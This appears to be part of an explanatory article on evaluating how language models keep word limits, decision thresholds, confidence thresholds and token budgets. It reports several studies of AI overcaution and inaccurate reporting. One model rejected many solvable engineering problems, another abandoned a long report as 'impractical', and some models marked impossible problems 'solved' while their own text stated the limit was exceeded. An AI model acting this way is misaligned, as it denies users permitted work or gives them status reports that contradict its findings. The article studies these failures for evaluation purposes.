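| Model, tested for a 2026 paper | Exactly | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 77.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
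| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were hardly better than GPT-4o at exact lengths unless reasoning was on, and all the newer models in the table were worse at maximums because they wrote too much. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 had an average deviation of 135%, which shows that some replies were far too long, since a reply can't be more than 100% too short. Confusing tokens with words would explain only part of this, since 100 English words are about 133 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 98.5 on maximums, which also suggests that a high score on them doesn't require much skill.

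None of these tests covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. *All evaluations*, a list of the benchmarks that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses, includes IFBench. Readers can look there for newer overall scores, but not for results on a particular word limit.

### The same limit in different words

Zhan and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a score depends on wording, so they changed only the sentence that sets the limit and kept the tasks, targets and counter the same. The table combines two rounds with the same 11 models. Both rounds included the plain wording, which scored 49.5% and 49.2%, so the score varied little by chance.

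| Wording | Compliance, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% and 49.2% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% and 27.9% |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7% |

These differences can't be explained by wordings that people find unclear. All five people who judged the wordings agreed that "no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, but that wording still lowered compliance by 12 points.

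Negative phrasing isn't the whole explanation either. Nine of the models complied with the plain wording 54.9% of the time, but with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" only 36.7% of the time, although that is a positive instruction. That sentence is longer than the plain wording and puts the number at the end. Compliance was 48.2% with a longer positive sentence that doesn't end with the number, so the number's position may matter too, but the sentences also differ in other ways.

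The wording of a limit can change which model scores highest. Claude Opus 4.8 led the second round with 80.7% under the plain wording. Under "Use no word count except N", it fell to 24.0% and fifth place, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.7%. Few people would write a limit that way, so this matters less for a product than for a benchmark that compares models with a single template. A developer should test the application's own wording and two or three natural alternatives, and report both the worst result and the average.

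Wording matters less when the limit is loose. With a limit of 8 to 12 words, compliance across six models was 89.4% with a positive instruction and 80.6% with one that began with "avoid".

### Small failure rates over many messages

A model that keeps a limit in most replies can still be likely to break it at least once in a long conversation. If the model complies with probability p in each reply and the replies are independent, it complies in all n replies with probability pⁿ. At 98% per reply, the chance of 40 compliant replies in a row is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

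| Compliance per message | All of 10 messages | All of 40 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

To get through 40 messages without a violation nine times out of ten, a model needs a compliance rate of about 99.7% per message.

Real failures are rarely independent. A model may break a word limit mostly when users ask for code, so the violations cluster in a few conversations. If a model keeps the limit in 98% of messages and each conversation has 40 messages, the share of conversations without violations can be anywhere from 20% to 98%. It is 98% if all the violations fall in 2% of conversations, where every message breaks the limit. It is 20% if no conversation has more than one violation, because the average of 0.8 violations per conversation then means that 80% of conversations contain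 one. Testers have to run whole conversations to measure this share.

A small test makes this even less certain. If 98 of 100 independent test replies comply, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 93% to just over 99%. Under the independence formula, the chance that all 40 messages comply then ranges from about 5% to 80%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is at least 99%, a tester needs about 300 independent replies without a failure.

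The same arithmetic applies to several rules within one reply. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, including a word-count range. With 80 rules, no model followed all of them in any reply. If each rule had held independently 98% of the time, about 20% of the replies would have been perfect, so at least some rules must have failed more often than that. The share of perfect replies doesn't show whether the word-count range was one of those rules, so a test with several rules should also record the result for each rule.

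## Testing whether compliance carries over to other numbers

A model that follows the instruction "at most 100 words" in 95% of its replies may be able to apply any word limit, or it may have learned only what a reply of about 100 words looks like. Either could produce the same compliance rate at 100, so a tester has to try other limits to distinguish them.

### Training on one range and testing on another

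Pyatkin and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on whether compliance carries over to other numbers in 2025. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with a verifiable reward on the same types of instruction as IFEval, and varied only the range of numbers in the training prompts. Test prompts that set a maximum number of sentences used values from 1 to 20.

| Numbers used in training | Example | Result on IFEval |
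|---|---|---|
| Different range from the test | 20 to 40 sentences | Consistently the lowest |
| Same range as the test | 1 to 20 sentences | Higher |
| Wider range that includes the test's | 1 to 20 sentences and beyond | About as high as the same range, often higher |

The range of numbers used in training affected the results, so some of what the model learned apparently depended on the numbers it was trained on. Adding numbers outside the test range did no harm, so a developer who doesn't know which limits users will set can safely train on a wide range. However, the wider range included the test values, so its good result doesn't show that the model could handle numbers it wasn't trained on.

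The low score may have another cause. An ordinary reply of ten sentences meets a maximum of 30 sentences even if the limit has no effect on the model. The training method scores each reply against other replies to the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt where every reply passes. Training on odd numbers from 1 to 20 and testing on even ones would keep the difficulty of the two sets about equal.

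The scores also cover all of IFEval, including instructions with no number to vary, such as a request for a particular data format, so they understate any effect of the range. The experiment tested one small model on types of instruction it had been trained on, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for today's leading models, or for a kind of limit the model wasn't trained on.

### Four kinds of transfer

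Limits can differ in several ways, and a model may handle one kind of change but not another, so each test should change only one thing.

| What changes | Example, starting from "at most 100 words" | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value | At most 137 words | Tasks, unit and wording |
| Unit | At most six sentences | Tasks and strictness |
| Wording | No more than 100 words | Tasks, value and counter |
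| Constraint type | Use the word "refund" exactly three times | Tasks |

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B on 48 IFEval prompts with word limits, setting the limit to every multiple of ten from 50 to 800. It used "at least", "at most" and "around" with each value, for a total of 10,944 prompts. Compliance rose and fell sharply between neighbouring values, especially with "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail.

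Any reply that meets a limit of 600 also meets 610, so the higher limit can't be harder in itself, and the model must have written different replies. Some of the jumps are probably chance. With 48 prompts, a true compliance rate of 80% can easily show up as anywhere from 69% to 91%. Sampling several replies to each prompt would show whether the model really complies less often with 610 than with 600.

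Dong and colleagues then expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten: the original, three rephrasings, three versions with a changed value or task, and three with an extra instruction that doesn't conflict with the original. The table shows the share of groups in which a model passed every prompt listed.

| Model | Original only | Original and 3 rephrasings | Original and 3 changed values or tasks | Original and 3 with an extra instruction | All 10 |
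|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 88.7% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.6% | 80.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 37.8% | 41.0% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 34.2% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

Most of the drop from left to right would appear even if every prompt were equally easy, so it isn't evidence of poor transfer. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in only 66% of groups. The differences between the middle columns are more informative. Changing the value or task lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score by about eight points more than rephrasing did, while for GPT-5 the difference was less than two points. The column for changed values or tasks doesn't isolate the effect of new values, because prompts without a number got a new task instead, and some edits also changed the comparison, as from "at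 least 400 words" to "around 450".

Training can improve a model's compliance at some lengths and worsen it at others. Zhang and colleagues trained their four models to imitate example replies, with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. Llama-3.1-8B's length score on long texts rose from 64.8 to 80.9, but its average error on a benchmark of short limits rose from 12.7 to 54.4. The other three models also got much worse at short limits. The researchers suspect that the long examples dominated the training. When they trained Llama with a length reward instead, its score on long texts rose to 90.4 and its average error on short limits fell to 6.6.

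The evidence on whether compliance carries over from one unit to another is mostly indirect. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested three models on summaries and biographies with limits in tokens, words and sentences. Telling the models how much they had written improved control in all three units, so the same difficulty in keeping track of length may affect each. That doesn't establish that a model trained on word limits will keep sentence limits.

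A fair comparison needs equally strict limits. If half of a model's unrestricted replies exceed 100 words and half exceed six sentences, the tester can compare "at most 100 words" with "at most six sentences" on the same tasks, since each limit requires the model to shorten about half of its replies. Comparing 100 words with 20 sentences would mostly show that the 20-sentence limit is looser.

The best evidence on how new wording affects compliance is still Zhan and colleagues' experiment, in which the least natural wording cut exact compliance from about 49% to 19%. The models Dong and colleagues tested generally did better with rephrasing than with the other kinds of change. A test should use natural wordings, perhaps including one with the number spelled out.

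Training on other instructions doesn't seem to replace training on length limits. When Pyatkin and colleagues left one category of instruction out of training at a time, the IFEval score fell most when that category was length limits or keywords. Leaving out rules about capital letters or format barely affected it.

Training a model to meet length limits can also make it worse at following other instructions. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward for length alone, its IFEval score fell from 85.9 to 73.4. When they also trained it to count its own words, the score fell only to 81.4. The length reward had little effect on the two Qwen models, one of which improved slightly.

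Broader training gives better results. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, trained a Tülu 3 model on about 22,000 English requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each. A program checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged the rest, such as style. Compliance with system prompts rose from 33.2% to 54.7%, although the training data consisted of single user requests. Peng and colleagues also report gains on constraint types not included in the training.

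Scores on IFBench have risen a lot since 2025, when GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. Grok 4.3 has the top score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%. But the instruction types are public and developers can train on them, so a high score no longer shows that a model can follow instructions it hasn't seen. To test that, testers have to write their own instructions, such as "Make the second paragraph exactly 12 words longer than the first", and keep them private.

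### Choosing the values for a sweep

A sweep gives a model the same tasks with many different limits. Published sweeps tend to use round numbers. *Plan-and-Write* (2025) asked for summaries of Amazon's 2023 shareholder letter in 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 words. These lengths cover a wide range, but the test can't show whether a 100-word limit is easier to follow than a 101-word limit, and it uses only one document.

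Models may treat round numbers differently from other numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined which numbers models choose when they can pick freely. Models trained to follow instructions avoided round numbers, but base models, which haven't had that training, did not. Choosing a number is a different task from obeying one, so this finding is only a reason to test both round and non-round limits.

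Suppose a model's replies to a set of questions run to about 150 words when there is no limit. A sweep could use these values:

| Kind of value | Limits in words | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Round and familiar | 50, 100, 200 | Compliance at the limits people usually set |
| Just either side of 100 | 97, 99, 101, 103 | Special treatment of 100 |
| Unusual | 73, 137, 218 | Dependence on familiar numbers |
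| Far below the natural length | 12, 25 | Trouble leaving things out |
| Far above it | 700, 1,500 | Trouble filling the space, or a ceiling on length |

With 30 tasks and three replies to each prompt, these 14 values need 1,260 replies per wording.

For values around 100, "exactly" is the most useful wording. If replies to "exactly 99 words" and "exactly 101 words" often have 100 words, the model is probably rounding the target to a familiar number. Comparing average lengths is much less sensitive. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of eight words, an 80% chance of detecting a one-word difference requires about 1,000 replies at each value, while a ten-word difference requires only about ten.

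The tester can plot actual length against requested length for the whole sweep. If asking for 50 more words produces about 50 more words at every point, the model is using the number, even if its output is always slightly too long or too short. If the line goes flat, the model has stopped responding to the number, as GPT-4o did at LIFEBench's longest targets.

Failures are harder to interpret when the limit is far from the task's natural length. A model that can't write 1,500 words on how to boil an egg may have no trouble writing 1,500 words about the French Revolution. The tester should repeat the extreme limits with tasks that suit them. If the model then complies, the earlier failure was due to the task rather than the number.

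The model would satisfy some values in the sweep even without the instruction. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) filtered out such constraints when they built *SEQUOR*, a benchmark based on real conversations. They collected replies to 100 tasks without stating the constraint, and kept the constraint only if at least 70% of the replies violated it. A sweep can keep easy values, but the results should include how often replies comply without the instruction. If 92% of unrestricted replies are under 300 words, 95% compliance with "at most 300 words" is a gain of only three percentage points.

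### Smooth decline or sudden break

Suppose compliance is 92% at 400 words and 40% at 800. A steady decline would give about 79% at 500, 66% at 600 and 53% at 700. A sudden drop between 600 and 700 might give 92%, 91% and 41% at those lengths. The two original measurements fit either pattern, so the tester has to test lengths between 400 and 800, and then more around any large drop.

Dai and Fan's method for finding counting capacity doesn't settle this, because a steady decline also fits two accuracy rates better than one and can pass their test without any break. The two-rate model needs a smooth curve as its rival. One option is a logistic curve, where p is the compliance rate, L is the limit, and a and b are constants to fit:

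ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b ln L

The tester can fit both models on some of the tasks and see which better predicts compliance on the rest. If they do equally well, there isn't enough data to claim a break.

Pass-or-fail scoring can also make a gradual decline look like a sudden break. Suppose a reply passes if its length is within 10% of the target, and the average shortfall grows slightly as the target increases. If replies vary around that average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, nearly all pass when the average shortfall is 3%, 98% pass at 6%, 69% at 9%, and 16% at 12%. A plot of length deviation would show that the shortfall grew steadily.

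Averaging can also hide a real break in compliance. If compliance drops abruptly above 300 words for summaries and above 900 for stories, the average over both falls in two steps, and an average over many kinds of task may look smooth. Separate results for each kind of task show where the breaks are. The tester should also check that the software's cap on output tokens didn't cause the drop.

### Limits among many other instructions

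A model that follows a word limit when it is the only instruction may break it in a prompt with dozens of other rules. In the table above, adding a single harmless instruction reduced the models' consistency about as much as changing the value or task did.

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, the best-known test of larger numbers, in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, and measured the share of those words that appeared. The best model included 68% of the words when given 500.

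Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had nearly perfect accuracy up to at least 150 keywords and then got worse. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the list grew. GPT-4o and some smaller models lost accuracy quickly, and the weakest levelled off at around 7% to 15%. When the list was moderately long, models were more likely to miss keywords from the last third than from the first. This bias peaked at around 150 to 200 keywords and then faded as the models missed words throughout the list.

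Newer models can handle far more keywords. Arize, which sells tools for monitoring and testing AI applications, reran the test in 2026. According to its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, current models included all 500 words, so the company built a vocabulary of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, though it dipped once at 4,000. With more keywords, models also failed in some new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the report was impractical.

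Arize used few runs for some models, with 56 calls in total for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But it reran three of the original models and got similar curves, so a change in method is unlikely to explain the improvement.

None of this tests whether models follow numeric limits. Once a model has written "revenue", it has permanently satisfied the instruction to include it, whereas every further word counts towards a word limit. Keywords also take up space, so a report that had to include 500 of them could not have met a 100-word limit. At 500 keywords, o3's reports were only about 1,500 tokens long, so Jaroslawicz and colleagues estimate that every third word had to be a keyword.

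To test whether a model still follows a word limit when it has many other instructions, the tester can keep the limit and the tasks fixed and add 10, 50 or 200 instructions that barely affect length, such as words to avoid. Putting the limit at the beginning, middle and end of the instructions in different runs will show whether its position matters.

### Limits over many turns

Canaverde and colleagues tested how well models keep following constraints over conversations of 50 turns. The constraints covered language, style, format and numbers, including limits such as "Answer in at most 100 words." They tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best.

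| How the user gave the constraints | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, two more added later | 63% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% |

A turn counted as correct only if the reply met every constraint in force. The 63% fall therefore partly reflects the move from one constraint to three, which makes every turn harder to pass. With a single constraint, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's accuracy fell by no more than 12%.

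Replacing the constraint brought accuracy back to its first-turn level, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a new instruction. Accuracy then often fell faster than it had at the start, so the length of the conversation still had some effect.

Some models may no longer have had the constraint in their input, because the software dropped early turns when a conversation outgrew the context window. That can't explain all of the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell with random additions and replacements, where every active constraint appeared within the previous 15 turns.

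A language model judged the replies, and a check found that it wrongly failed about 12% of those that met their constraint. Peng and colleagues found that models are particularly poor at verifying length and keywords, so these results are a rough guide to word limits at best. Peng and colleagues' own training raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points at every turn of a three-turn test, but the trained model's accuracy still fell from 79.4% on the first turn to 54.0% on the third.

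The tester can state a word limit once, continue with ordinary questions for as many turns as users typically do, and count the words in each reply with a program. The tester should also ask each question in a new conversation with the same limit. If the reply to question 40 is too long in both, the question is the likely cause. If it is too long only in the original conversation, the limit has lost its effect. The tester can then run another copy of the long conversation, stating the limit for the first time just before question 40, to see whether the problem is the distance from the instruction or the length of the conversation itself.

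## Testing decision thresholds and budgets

To test a decision threshold, such as a limit on refunds, the tester has to compare the model's action with the one the rule requires. To test a budget, the tester needs a record of what the model used to see whether it stopped in time. A word counter isn't enough for either test.

### From the number to the decision

To apply "Refuse refunds above $50", the model has to find the amount, express it in the same unit as the limit, compare the two numbers, handle the case where they are equal, and act on the result. Testing a few amounts covers most of these steps. "Allow" here means only that the limit doesn't rule out the refund.

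| Refund requested | "Refuse refunds above $50" | "Refuse refunds of $50 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| $49.99 | Allow | Allow |
| $50.00 | Allow | Refuse |
| $50.01 | Refuse | Refuse |
| €48.00 | Depends on the exchange rate | Depends on the exchange rate |

Only the amount should change between conversations. The amounts $5 and $500 are also worth testing, because a model that gets those wrong has a more serious problem than misjudging the boundary.

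The euro request has no correct answer yet because the instruction doesn't include an exchange rate or specify whether to use the rate on the day of purchase or the day of the refund. At $1.10 per euro, €48 is $52.80, which is over the limit, but at $1.03 it is $49.44, which is within it. The author could set a limit for each currency, supply the converted amount, or have the model pass such requests to a person.

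Even when the limit is in dollars, the model may compare the wrong amount to it. If a customer returns a $45 jacket and also wants the $9 delivery charge back, the refund is $45 or $54, depending on whether delivery counts. Two $30 refunds on one order are each within the limit but exceed it together. The tester can't score these cases until the author has decided which total the limit applies to.

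*An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (Messi, Pärn and colleagues, 2026) lists errors of this kind from a system that answers questions about indoor air quality. In early versions, a language model compared the sensor readings with published limits. The researchers say they moved the comparison into ordinary code because of these errors. They didn't run a controlled evaluation, so there is no error rate, but the cases show how different steps can fail.

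| What the model reported | What was true | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine particles at 17.2 µg/m³ exceeded the US daily standard | That standard is 35; the reading exceeded the World Health Organization's guideline of 15 | Choosing the limit |
| Organic vapours at 0.64 parts per million (ppm) were below a limit of 0.8 | The reading was 1.25 and the limit 0.102 | Finding both numbers |
| An air-quality score of 0 meant little pollution | 0 is the worst score on the scale | Direction of the comparison |
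| A reading of 0.08 ppm broke a limit of 0.061 in one turn and was acceptable in the next | The system had supplied the limit in only one of the turns | Finding the limit |

In the first case, the warning was justified but the reason was wrong, so the model would have passed a test that checked only for a warning. Even after the researchers told it to cite the source of every limit, the model applied a limit of 0.07 ppm that wasn't in the records.

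The code that replaced the model's comparisons applies a limit only if the limit and the reading are in the same unit. Otherwise, it leaves the reading unrated. Under the same policy, a person would review the €48 refund.

### Calculating a limit and rejecting what exceeds it

A model can get every step right up to the comparison and still take the wrong action. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, tested this in October 2026 with engineering problems, some of them impossible. A steel beam collapses above a certain load, and a spinning disk bursts above a certain speed. Two independent solvers calculated each limit, so the researchers could place the stated load or speed at a known distance from it:

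margin = stated value / limit − 1

A load factor of 2.211 against a limit of 1.701, for example, has a margin of 30%.

Each beam problem asks for four quantities, three of which don't depend on the stated load. The fourth is the bending moment that remains after the beam is loaded and unloaded, which has no valid value if the load would have made the beam collapse. The model gives the whole reply one status, "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt doesn't warn that some problems are impossible. In separate calls, the researchers asked only for the limit.

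| Model | Limits calculated precisely enough | Impossible beams rejected | Impossible disks rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 15 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 17 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 18 |

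None of these six models rejected a problem that had a solution. The last three accepted beams loaded 10% to 30% beyond collapse. Poor arithmetic can't explain these mistakes, because every model's median error in calculating a limit was 0.014% or less.

The three models accepted 74 impossible problems between them, not counting six calls in which Gemini returned no answer. In 27 of the 74 replies, all from the two Opus models, the text stated the violation or printed a limit below the stated value, and the status was still "solved". Another 29 solved a different problem, for example by assuming a stronger beam. The remaining 18 showed no sign of a check. (A text-matching program sorted the replies, and a second model's coding only partly confirmed its results.)

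A refund assistant could fail in the same way, by writing that $60 is above the $50 limit and then issuing the refund. The tester has to check both the assistant's explanation and whether it issued the refund.

Some of the misses came from ambiguity. The beams have two sections of different strength, and the original text didn't specify that the weaker one governs where they meet. If the stronger one governs, all but six of the impossible beams become possible. When Yang and Wang stated the rule and said the data were exact, Opus 5's rejections rose only from 0 to 5 of 20. It still accepted the other 15, although for 13 of them it stated that the load was impossible.

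The form of the question mattered more. On new problems, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs when the prompt asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. When the prompt asked for full answers to the same 40 problems, it accepted 21, despite an instruction to decline if any requested quantity had no valid value. Gemini 3.8 Flash, tested only on beams, rejected all 20 impossible designs when asked only whether they could work. It accepted 6 when asked for full answers, and sometimes returned no answer. A test that asks only "Is $60 above the limit?" may therefore overstate how well a model applies the limit while looking up an order and writing to a customer.

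A test also needs cases the model should accept, because testing only cases it should reject can hide excessive rejection. In the first experiment, GPT-6 Luna rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 solvable problems.

In one set of problems, Fable 5.1 accepted all six beams at 0.03% beyond collapse and rejected all six at 0.1%. That could reflect a tolerance for small excesses, which is defensible in engineering, where a printed figure may be rounded. But the same tolerance would allow a refund of $50.01, which violates a $50 limit by 0.02%.

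### Thresholds on the model's own confidence

An instruction can state a confidence threshold directly, as in "answer only if you are at least 75% sure", or a scoring rule can imply one. Under a rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p points on average, so the model should answer when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

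A penalty can imply the same threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L, and an abstention earns nothing, answering pays when:

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 3 points gives a threshold of 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Yang and Wang tested the 9-point penalty on their engineering problems. Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 5, with no false alarms, but Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 16 of 20 beams that had a solution, so a higher rejection rate can reflect better judgment or just more refusals.

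Moon examined this problem in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (November 2026). The main test used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three stages of each model's training. The models answered 500 factual questions with the threshold t stated as 50%, 75% or 90%. One prompt stated only the scoring rule. Another added a line telling the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained.

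| Model | Rule only: 50% / 75% / 90% | Rule and reply format: 50% / 75% / 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24% / 20% / 19% | 93% / 91% / 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% / 70% / 68% | 97% / 97% / 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% / 17% / 19% | 63% / 66% / 66% |
| Phi-4 | 17% / 16% / 14% | 38% / 40% / 41% |

A model that follows the threshold can't abstain less often as the threshold rises, unless its estimates change too. Adding the reply format raised average abstention at a 75% threshold from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention. With the rule alone, abstention fell slightly as the threshold rose. Permission to reply "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55% abstention, far more than the rule alone. Someone who saw only the 91% figure might conclude that the models were applying a strict threshold.

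An abstention rate of 93% can't rise much, so the averages in the last column are weak evidence on their own. But the rates for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 started much lower and still rose by only about three points.

The models may also have estimated that almost every answer had less than a 50% chance of being right. Abstaining at all three thresholds would then follow the rule, but the estimates would be poor. Moon checked this by asking each model whether its own answer was correct and calibrating the results against the answer key. With a 50% threshold on these calibrated estimates, the models would have answered 46% of the questions and gotten 71% of those right.

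If a model declines a question at a 50% threshold but answers it at 90%, no fixed confidence estimate explains both decisions, because it would have to be at most 50% and at least 90%. With the rule alone, an average of 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal across five thresholds, and the figure was 40% for one version of OLMo 3. Some reversals may be noise, or the number in the prompt may have changed the model's estimate.

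#### Estimating the effective threshold

Moon gave the models a probability that their answer was correct, to separate poor estimates of that probability from poor use of the threshold. Each prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability (from 20% to 95%) that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule. The model then chose whether to give the answer or abstain.

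The effective threshold is the stated probability at which the model is equally likely to do either. Moon estimated it with a logistic curve, where P is the probability that the model gives the answer, c is the stated probability, c* is the effective threshold and s is how sharply the model switches:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s × [ln(c / (1 − c)) − ln(c* / (1 − c*))]

If the model follows the rule, c* equals the threshold in the prompt and s is very large. These are the estimates for three of the final versions:

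| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 55% | 64% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 40% | 55% | 62% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 11% | 7% | 5% |

As the stated threshold rose, the effective thresholds of OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 rose far too little. Tulu 3's fell, although its values are extrapolations below the lowest probability tested. The models also shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as the stated probability increased. With a threshold of 90% and a stated probability of 80%, OLMo 3 should abstain, but its fitted curve gives a 64% chance of answering.

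Moon also scored the response to the threshold, with 1 for following the rule perfectly and 0 for ignoring the threshold. The 12 versions averaged 0.037. The average rose to 0.182 when the prompt gave only the numbers, without the question and answer. As in the engineering test, the models did better when the task was closer to a simple comparison. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with the question included, but its decisions about its own answers hardly changed with the threshold.

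#### Training on a threshold

Training on a few thresholds doesn't necessarily carry over to others. After Moon trained OLMo 3 at thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold it hadn't been trained on. A version trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at the untrained 75%. This version also had more training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

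Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt almost eliminated the training's effect. At a threshold of 75%, it raised the share of questions the first trained model answered from 1% to about 93%. A decision threshold therefore needs testing alongside the length instructions it will be used with.

Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. There are no comparable results for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

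Testers need to define what counts as an abstention, just as they need to define what counts as a word. A grading model counted 20% of one reasoning model's replies as abstentions, while a program that searched the first sentence of each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" counted 1%.

### Telling, showing and stopping

A developer can set a budget in three ways, and each tests something different.

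| Arrangement | What the model has to do | What a violation would show |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states the limit | Track its use and finish in time | Poor tracking, poor planning or a different priority |
| The software also shows what remains | Finish in time | Poor planning or a different priority |
| The software stops the run at the limit | Nothing, as far as the limit is concerned | A fault in the software |

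The outside stop, like the output cap in a test of word limits, should be well above the stated limit, because a stop at the limit would force every run to comply. If the stated budget is 100,000 tokens and the stop is at 300,000, for example, a model might finish its report at 95,000 tokens, within the budget, or exceed the budget and continue until the stop ends the run. Repeating the test without the countdown shows how much the model depends on it.

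The tester should also record how much of the budget the model left unused and whether it finished the work, since a model can stay within any budget by giving up early. Liu and colleagues' search agents, for instance, often left tool calls unused.

### What causes real overruns

Overruns in deployed systems often have causes besides the model. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, found mostly by searching the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. In one, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan picked these projects partly because their users had reported such problems, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are.

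The catalogue has another 47 entries, including requests for missing budget features. Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism. The sorting is rough, as two people working separately agreed only moderately on it. Khan doesn't divide the entries into model failures and accounting failures, but the mechanisms suggest a tentative split:

| Likely source | Mechanisms in the catalogue | Entries |
|---|---|---|
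| The agent's behaviour | Retry loops (27) | 27 |
| Accounting and missing controls | Costs hard to see (22), no budget feature (12), settings silently dropped (6) | 40 |
| Either or both | Growing context (13), growing storage (13), delegation to other agents (11), images and other media (6) | 43 |

In a retry loop, an agent repeats a failing step, and each attempt uses up more of its budget. A better model might detect the loop and stop, but the software is still partly at fault if it allows unlimited attempts.

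Accounting failures can make even a model that follows its instructions perfectly exceed its token budget. In Mastra, an agent framework, a token limiter didn't run on every pass through the agent's loop, and a component that observes agents used as many as two million tokens in a single call. If the countdown the model is given leaves out that call, the model can't allow for it.

Some incidents don't fit neatly into either category. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because of a loop in compaction, the step that shortens a long conversation by summarizing it. A model may write each summary, but the surrounding program controls when compaction runs.

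Delegation adds a timing problem. Suppose two agents share a budget with $5 left. Both check the balance before either pays, and each spends $4. Together they spend $8, although each stayed within the balance it saw. In Khan's reproduction of this fault, uncoordinated agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while a counter that made them take turns prevented overspending every time.

A budget can also fail because the program counts the wrong unit. Ten calls at one cent each cost 10 cents, but ten calls with long documents attached might cost $5. In Khan's tests with a cap of about half a cent, programs that limited only the number of steps overshot by up to 1,395% of the cap. The percentage looks large because the cap was tiny, but a step limit wouldn't track cost under a larger cap either. Programs that check the cost only after each call overshoot less, since only one call can take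 them past the cap.

Before attributing an overrun to the model, the tester should compare the countdown with the provider's bill, including charges for failed calls and any other agents' work.

### Accounting tasks on $1 to $50

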